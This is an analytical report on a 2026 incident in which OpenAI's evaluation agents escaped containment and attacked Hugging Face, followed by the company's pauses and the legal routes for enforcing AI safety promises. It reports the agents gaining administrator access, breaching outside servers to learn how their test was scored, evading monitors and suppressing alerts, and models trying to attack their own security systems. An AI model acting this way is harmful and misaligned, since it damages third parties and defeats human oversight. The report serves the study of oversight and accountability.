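On paper, the system worked, since the framework called for staff to be on call around the clock to investigate and respond to security incidents, and they did investigate. But the framework set no test for when they should halt an evaluation, so they had to rely on their own judgment about behaviour that few people had seen before. OpenAI also had an incident response plan, which the Frontier Governance Framework had described a month earlier. After the attack, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a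 run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the plan had not settled those questions.

### The decision to resume testing

On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the service they had been using for messages. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed the route agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

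Restarting the tests is the decision hardest to defend. The company had two earlier warnings about the same agents, and it had fixed a technical fault without finding out why the agents had caused it. But the Preparedness Framework did not require the advisory group, the chief executive or the SSC to approve a restart.

The strongest case that OpenAI broke the framework relies on the rule that large-scale internal deployments need adequate safeguards against misaligned behaviour. That rule applied if an evaluation with more than a thousand agents counted as a large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI could answer that an evaluation is not a deployment, and that the framework lists monitoring only as an example of a possible safeguard. The framework does not define "large-scale" or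 "deployment", and in unclear cases the advisory group decides whether the framework covers a model.

The framework may have contributed to the danger. To measure everything a model can do, it calls for testing a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. This is reasonable, because a model's refusal to hack doesn't show how well it could. But it also makes testing one of the most dangerous stages of a model's development, and the framework set no equally precise standard for containing the tests. The need for realistic testing doesn't explain why monitors were missing, since they would not have made the agents less capable. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

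### The attack and its discovery

By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the attack was at its height until 13 July. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the decisions of May and June.

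The agents were taking a hacking test that included problems no OpenAI model had solved. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. Their reasoning shows that most joined the attack to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether answers looked legitimate, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

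OpenAI found out late:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring alert led OpenAI to discover agents inside its own research systems, where they had gained administrator access. It began stopping the evaluations.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.
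- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

There is no public evidence that the SSC knew about any of this before 20 July. The people leading the response in early July had not heard about the message board, so a committee of part-time directors probably had not either. The committee could have demanded reports under the framework, but it would have needed to know what to ask for. Its first publicly known involvement came after the attack, when OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI has not said what that oversight involved or whether the committee asked for any changes.

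OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof that let the evaluation continue on 27 June. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What OpenAI stopped

Over the next two months OpenAI halted or delayed work on several occasions:

| When | What OpenAI held back | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
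| Late July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The incident |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier training run | The incident, and signs that a model called Astra might be Critical |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Astra's test results |
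| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model in training had reached the internet |
| From late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that these pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The company did say that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI could otherwise use that computing power for research or customers.

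OpenAI's September training pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its rebuilt environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents.

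Separately, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release, tested the promise to halt. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter controls and let the rest continue. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run, for a future version of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to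 get that designation.

The Preparedness Framework still contained no safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had also promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, and whether it kept that promise depends on two points of interpretation.

The first is when the duty to halt began. OpenAI could argue that it began on 1 September, when the company made its formal finding. But the Frontier Governance Framework says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under that more cautious practice, the duty began on 7 August, and OpenAI did not fully comply because it continued some of Astra's development.

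It is also unclear what counts as having "specified" safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had publicly described its isolation, monitoring and access controls for Astra and declared them sufficient. The framework doesn't say where OpenAI must specify such controls, so a series of blog posts may satisfy its wording. The posts don't satisfy its purpose, though, because the framework calls for a standard that OpenAI could measure a model against, and OpenAI instead chose Astra's protections while developing Astra and then judged them good enough. Not For Private Gain describes the protections as improvised at the moment of need.

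The improvised safeguards may still be good. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get around its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest problems from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what counted as passing. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the SSC had approved the release.

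OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for defensive work. This was a commercial sacrifice, though a much smaller one than withholding the model would have been.

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a revised version by 18 November, when the text was 19 months old. OpenAI had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, though it could have done so and decided not to change it. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said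 it was working on a framework to codify this.

By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. This requirement fills much of the gap that the July incident exposed. But the same post says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. If "may" makes the group's review optional, its role is weaker than in 2025, when it was supposed to review every model the framework covered.

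### Whether the framework or the incident stopped OpenAI

OpenAI credits the framework with much of its caution, and Astra is the best evidence for that claim. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced a pause of some Astra work the day after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and the same finding led it to monitor all of Astra's use of software tools. Because the threshold was fixed in advance, it was harder for the company to treat Astra's hacking results simply as good news about its next product.

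The timing of the other pauses suggests that the incident prompted them. OpenAI stopped research runs in late July, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was only at the High level, where the framework does not require a halt in development. The September pause also followed a containment failure, not a test result. Even the controls on Astra owed a good deal to the incident, because OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems when the results came in.

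Public pressure is a weaker explanation for the first pauses. OpenAI began stopping evaluations on 19 July, two days before it publicly admitted responsibility, and it had good reason to fear that its agents would attack someone else. Much of the political pressure came later. CNA reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter on 9 September calling its decision to continue testing "reckless". By then, the company had restarted its largest run and begun releasing Astra. Pressure may have made OpenAI more cautious later that month, when it paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but there is no direct evidence of this.

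OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither explanation neatly. The framework treats a model's ability to follow instructions as one possible safeguard among several and sets no pass mark for it. OpenAI tightened its requirements for aligned behaviour after the incident, and those newer, mostly unwritten standards are the most likely reason for the decision. The company has not disclosed whether its executives made the decision or the SSC ordered it.

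The incident probably did more than the framework to make OpenAI stop. The framework identified which model to worry about, but it did not prevent OpenAI from continuing to develop that model without a written standard for the Critical level.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, Branch (2026) argued that the attack demonstrated the limits of voluntary risk management and that Congress should replace companies' discretion with enforceable standards. His case is strong, but enforcing companies' existing frameworks would not have been enough. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could let the evaluation continue without clearly breaking any rule in the Preparedness Framework, so even full enforcement by a court would not have stopped the agents.

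## How regulators and courts can enforce a company's safety promises

A company can break the law without breaking its own safety framework. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, it relied on two laws much older than the AI industry. One bars businesses from misleading the public, and the other lets the state stop conduct that endangers the public. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that no other state had sued specifically over the cyberattacks.

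### California's case against OpenAI

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. It is unfair, roughly, if it does more harm than good, though courts disagree about the exact test. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

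The California Attorney General's deception claim centres on OpenAI's alleged assurances to the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from these models during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also calls the company's wider promises about safety and security deceptive because, it says, OpenAI was building models that cheated on tasks and tried to deceive their monitors (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

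OpenAI's assurance of constant oversight seems to be the best one for the state to challenge, because a court can check it. A general claim to take safety seriously is much harder to prove false. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors during the July evaluation, but the state will still have to identify particular public statements and show that they covered this kind of testing.

The second claim is public nuisance, which under Californian law means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from OpenAI's testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything. California previously used nuisance law to sue companies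 that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger, and they settled in 2019 for $305 million.

The complaint describes the Hugging Face incident as one of many. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The count of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports. Nobody has confirmed that each incident was a cyberattack, and some may have been minor. But if the state's figures are right, its investigation found about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

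The state says it still knows too little, and its complaint accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

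That last point is a fair complaint about priorities, but it is a weak legal defence because other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's statements true. Those failures might help OpenAI defend against the unfairness claim, if it can show its testing was no riskier than the industry's normal practice.

All of this is still alleged, and no court is known to have ruled on either claim. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the newly filed case in his newsletter on 22 November.

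### What OpenAI could have to pay or change

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation, that comes to:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 from the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC together

For a company that signs contracts worth billions of dollars, this is nothing. But the law does not define a single violation, and the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts. The last two rows of this table use invented numbers:

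| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each misleading statement, counted once | 20 | $50,000 |
| Each Californian user whom a statement was likely to mislead | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

Counting statements produces a smaller penalty than counting incidents, unless the court also counts the people who received each statement. California won $302 million that way from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted individual copies of misleading materials and upheld about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. But those materials went to doctors and patients who were choosing an operation. Most ChatGPT users have probably never read anything about how OpenAI tests experimental models, so the state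 would struggle to show that the company had misled all of them.

The state could also have sought penalties under California's false-advertising law, which the caption of the OpenAI complaint does not cite. In a case against Hyundai, the California Attorney General sought penalties under both that law and the Unfair Competition Law. Using both can double the penalty for the same statement. The $2,500 figure is a maximum. The judge must impose some penalty for a proven violation but sets the amount, considering how serious and persistent the misconduct was and how much the defendant can afford.

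An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could matter far more. California wants one that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and test its models in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it has already done much of this, including its new rule on pausing work after a severe alert. OpenAI can currently drop that rule whenever it likes, but doing so would be contempt of court if a judge had ordered the company to follow it. A negotiated settlement could have the same effect, and might be more detailed than an order a judge would feel qualified to write.

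OpenAI may argue that its new safeguards make an injunction unnecessary. But the state can point to OpenAI's own report in October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be a very large sum or almost nothing. OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the attack, so there are no profits from its sale to give up. GPT-5.6 Sol did earn money, but the state would have to separate what OpenAI earned through unsafe testing from what it would have earned anyway. The state might argue that skipping precautions got products to market sooner, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

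### Deception claims by other states and private groups

Most American states have a consumer-protection law resembling California's. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users, and wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Its lawsuit cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of its compute. Florida alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%, on older hardware, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

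Nobody could have sued directly to make OpenAI deliver those chips. In a deception case, though, the promise can be evidence that the company presented itself as more careful than it was. Florida will have to deal with the pledge's vague schedule, and a broken promise is not automatically deceptive. If OpenAI meant to provide the compute when it announced the pledge and changed its mind later, the announcement was not a lie. The state would have a better argument if OpenAI kept taking credit for the pledge after deciding not to honour it.

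State investigators can also obtain information that no safety framework requires a company to share. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August about the Hugging Face attack. Alabama then subpoenaed the company for the name of everyone there who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. This could identify useful witnesses, but also make employees more reluctant to put their concerns in writing.

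Private plaintiffs can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property because of the practice. They can seek an injunction and the return of money the defendant took from them. Unlike the state, they cannot seek civil penalties. Four nonprofits sued on 12 November, four days before the state. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants, so it avoids OpenAI's objection about being singled out. Its examples include an agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and one that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

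The nonprofits may have difficulty showing that they lost anything themselves. A 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court may help them, because it held that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff and money to respond to a threat to its mission. The size of their request is also a problem. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the case as an attempt to stop the five companies from developing advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. A judge is much more likely to order better monitoring than to halt most of an industry.

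Someone directly harmed by an AI agent could sue for damages without relying on any promise by the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should apply the rule for unusually dangerous activities, under which whoever runs the activity pays for the harm even if they were careful. Courts would first have to accept that advanced AI is comparable to those activities. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must prove carelessness, and a company's own safety framework can be useful evidence of what it thought reasonable care required.

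### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. Under the FTC's three-part test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers, those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a customer who thinks an AI company has lied can complain to the agency but cannot sue under that section.

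In a case about catastrophic risk, the FTC may find materiality hardest to prove, meaning that the promise was likely to affect customers' decisions. A promise not to share a customer's files plainly affects whether the customer buys a chatbot, but a promise about how the company contains unreleased research models may not. The FTC would have a stronger case against a developer that sells its products to businesses partly on its reputation for safety.

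The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. For example, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises, most of which no law had required it to make, and finalised an order in 2012. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

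The FTC has been investigating OpenAI and other AI developers. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball wrote on 2 October that the inquiry was likely to escalate. The commission is not publicly known to have accused any of the developers of deception as a result. Unlike California's authority, the FTC's mostly covers businesses run for profit, so the commission could bring a case against OpenAI Group PBC but perhaps not against the Foundation.

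### SB 53 and the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company that made no safety promises would face little legal risk under deception law, but SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework or about how they manage catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

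Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, but still tiny for these companies. Anthropic was earning $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The first well-known accusation came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released its software-writing model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul promises, alleged that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. If the allegation is true, OpenAI violated SB 53, which makes it illegal for a developer not to follow its own framework.

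OpenAI denied it, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model lacked the second. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or court ruling had publicly followed by mid-November.

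The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the framework's table of safeguards attached the requirement to the High cybersecurity level, with no condition about long periods of independent work. But OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose to some extent, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less able to escape control. An attorney general choosing a first case under a new law might well prefer one with a clearer breach and an actual victim.

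Although the Hugging Face attack gave California a victim to cite, the state did not bring a separate claim under SB 53 and has not explained why. The likely reason is that general consumer law fit the case better. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework under the law also contains little about internal research models. In an unfair-competition case, the state can rely on anything OpenAI told the public, in any document.

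SB 53 may do more by bringing information to light than by imposing fines. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing the gravest risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, which gives some of them more security than OpenAI's staff had when the company could threaten their equity. But the reporting duty has gaps. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of OpenAI's 80 incidents might not qualify.

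The state's power also depends on the federal government. Bonta noted in the announcement of his subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that he had opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. A federal ban on state AI laws could end SB 53, but it would probably do less damage to the lawsuit against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every kind of business.

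### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. If a developer makes one of the most powerful models available in Europe, the Act requires it to test the model, assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The code describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

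The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is harder to abandon than other voluntary commitments, because a signatory that withdrew would lose an easy way to prove compliance with the AI Act and would still have to meet all of the Act's underlying duties. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but the European Commission takes a company's commitments under it into account when it sets a fine.

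The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, ultimately, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a frontier developer so far.

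Members of the public cannot bring these cases. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, but the Commission decides what to do.

The Hugging Face attack also exposes a limit of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Signatories to the code agree to manage risk throughout a model's development, but the code's link to binding duties is weakest for models that the developer never plans to release, such as OpenAI's main research model.

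### Promises in a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must describe itself in a prospectus, and American securities law treats false statements there more severely than almost any others. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

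Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. Suppose a false statement about its safety testing came to light and the shares fell to $60. The most that buyers in the offering could claim would be:

($83 − $60) × 980 million = about $22.5 billion

Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day of trading could still claim only $23 a share, because section 11 measures the loss from the offering price. Anthropic could also reduce the damages by showing that part of the fall in the share price had another cause. Even so, this is by far the largest sum that a company could owe under any of these laws for an inaccurate safety statement, and lawyers for large investors have a strong reason to look for errors.

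A growing number of companies can face such claims. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing the same month, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). OpenAI's position will change when it publishes a prospectus and sells shares under it.

Securities law protects investors, whose interests can conflict with the public's. If Anthropic dropped a safeguard to release a profitable model sooner and the share price rose, investors would have no loss to recover. A statement that was accurate on the day of the offering also does not become false because the company later changes its policy. Companies can protect themselves further by listing every way their safety measures might fail. Statements of opinion carry even less legal risk, because if a company sincerely believes its safeguards are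 adequate, investors usually need to show that it left out facts that would have made this belief look unfounded.

The routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | California's attorney general, local prosecutors, people who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Injunction; penalties for public prosecutors |
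| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | A material statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers | A long-lasting order |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A missing or broken framework, a misleading statement or an unreported incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the Act's duties | Up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Buyers of the offered shares | A material error or omission in the registration statement | Compensation for investors' losses |

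### Whether enforceable promises become weaker promises

The main objection to all this is that companies will promise less if courts can hold them to what they say. American lawmakers have taken a similar worry seriously before. In 1995 Congress protected many corporate forecasts from securities lawsuits, partly because fear of those lawsuits was discouraging companies from making forecasts at all. (The protection does not cover initial public offerings.)

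AI developers have already responded in this way. OpenAI left its promise to halt development at the Critical level out of the framework it wrote for regulators and kept it in the voluntary one. Anthropic had separated its documents earlier, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

The timing of OpenAI's regulatory framework supports the case slightly. OpenAI published it less than four months after the GPT-5.3-Codex accusation, which had shown how an ambiguous sentence could become a legal problem. But the company also needed a document that would satisfy the EU before August, so the accusation may not have influenced the decision.

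A weaker promise may still protect the public better if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a strict voluntary promise would prevent 10 units of harm but has only a 30% chance of surviving until the company needs it. An enforceable promise would prevent 5 units and has a 90% chance:

- voluntary: 10 × 0.3 = 3
- enforceable: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

With these invented figures, the enforceable promise is better if it prevents more than about 3.3 units. The calculation doesn't hold if the company removes the one promise that matters in an emergency. A rule about publishing reports on time may be fully enforceable and still not replace a rule about stopping a dangerous model.

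Companies have also weakened promises that nobody could enforce, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's promises to pause. SB 53 gave Anthropic little reason to weaken its promise, because the company had a separate document for the state. So the objection is right about what companies write in legal documents, but it assumes that the stricter voluntary promises would otherwise have lasted, and several did not.

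Supporters of regulation answer that a legal minimum stops companies from withdrawing their commitments. SB 53 does this only in part. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, so the developer can no longer publish nothing, as Mistral did after Seoul. But the law lets the company decide most of the framework's strength. The company can set modest thresholds, or weaken good ones later as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

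California has had a similar rule for websites since 2004. Companies that collect Californians' personal information must post a privacy policy and follow it. Almost every website now has one, but many are long and reserve the right to do nearly anything with the data. The rule made companies disclose their practices and held them somewhat accountable for lies, but it did not by itself do much to protect privacy. SB 53 could easily lead to similar disclosure and accountability without making AI much safer.

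A legal minimum would do more if it set some of the content of companies' commitments, as the EU code modestly does by requiring measurable risk tiers. Companies may welcome stricter rules if their competitors have to follow them too, which was Anthropic's reasoning when it stopped promising to pause alone. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had asked California to toughen a safety law. Such requests deserve some suspicion. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepted that many in the industry hold their views on safety sincerely. He also thought commercial considerations were a major factor, because cheaper models threaten the big American labs. A rule can improve safety and also hurt competitors, so lawmakers have to judge it by its effects rather than by who asked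 for it.

### Promises that no law reaches

Some important promises fall outside all these laws, and the clearest example is Anthropic's original promise to pause. No law had required the promise, and the company withdrew it openly before it had to act on it, so there was no false statement to punish. An employee who joined because of the promise could try a contract claim, since courts sometimes enforce a clear promise when someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. But the policy was a public document that the board could revise, not an offer to particular employees, and it would be hard to prove how the change had harmed any of them.

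Regulators and courts also cannot enforce the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project, because OpenAI decides whether such a project exists. A deception case might be possible if OpenAI publicly claimed to be following the promise while secretly doing the opposite.

Vague commitments, such as those to "strongly consider" a pause or "work toward" sharing information, are hard to enforce because a regulator could rarely prove a breach. The laws also don't cover every developer. A company with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework under SB 53, and one that sells nothing in Europe or the United States can ignore most of these laws, even if it signed the Seoul commitments.

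The largest remaining gap is models that developers use only internally. These models have no customers to mislead, they may never enter the European market, and a company can write its framework to cover few of them. California's nuisance claim is the best available attempt to reach them because it depends on the danger to the public rather than on OpenAI's promises. If the court rejects that claim, a developer that says little about its internal testing will face little legal risk until someone outside the company is hurt.

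## The 2026 White House accord and outside evaluators inside companies

Laws are hard to apply to models that a developer uses only internally, but outsiders can examine those models if the developer gives them access. In autumn 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that covers models in training. Two of the six, Anthropic and OpenAI, also agreed to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff.

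### What the companies signed

Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. All of these companies except xAI had made the White House commitments of 2023. The new text fills a single page, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

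1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
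4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer directly addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also applies during training, whereas the framework California can enforce against OpenAI mainly covers released models.

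The auditor's task is to check whether controls operate as intended, but controls can do so and still be too weak. OpenAI ran its July evaluation without chain-of-thought monitors, and an auditor who checked only the controls OpenAI meant to use might have found nothing wrong. The accord calls for "robust" controls but sets no standard for robustness.

The accord also does not define what makes an auditor or a committee independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no set testing method, so each company can choose both. The quoted wording contains no deadlines, no danger level at which a company must stop, and no duty to publish what the auditor finds. On publication, the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, which required public reports on major models.

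The accord has no legal force because it is a joint statement by a president and six executives, not a law passed by Congress or a rule adopted by an agency. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that ignored the accord would risk a legal case mainly if it misled people about what it had done.

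### What followed the signing

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) identified the force's head as Jay Clayton. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. The reported duties don't include inspecting the signatories or ruling on complaints about them.

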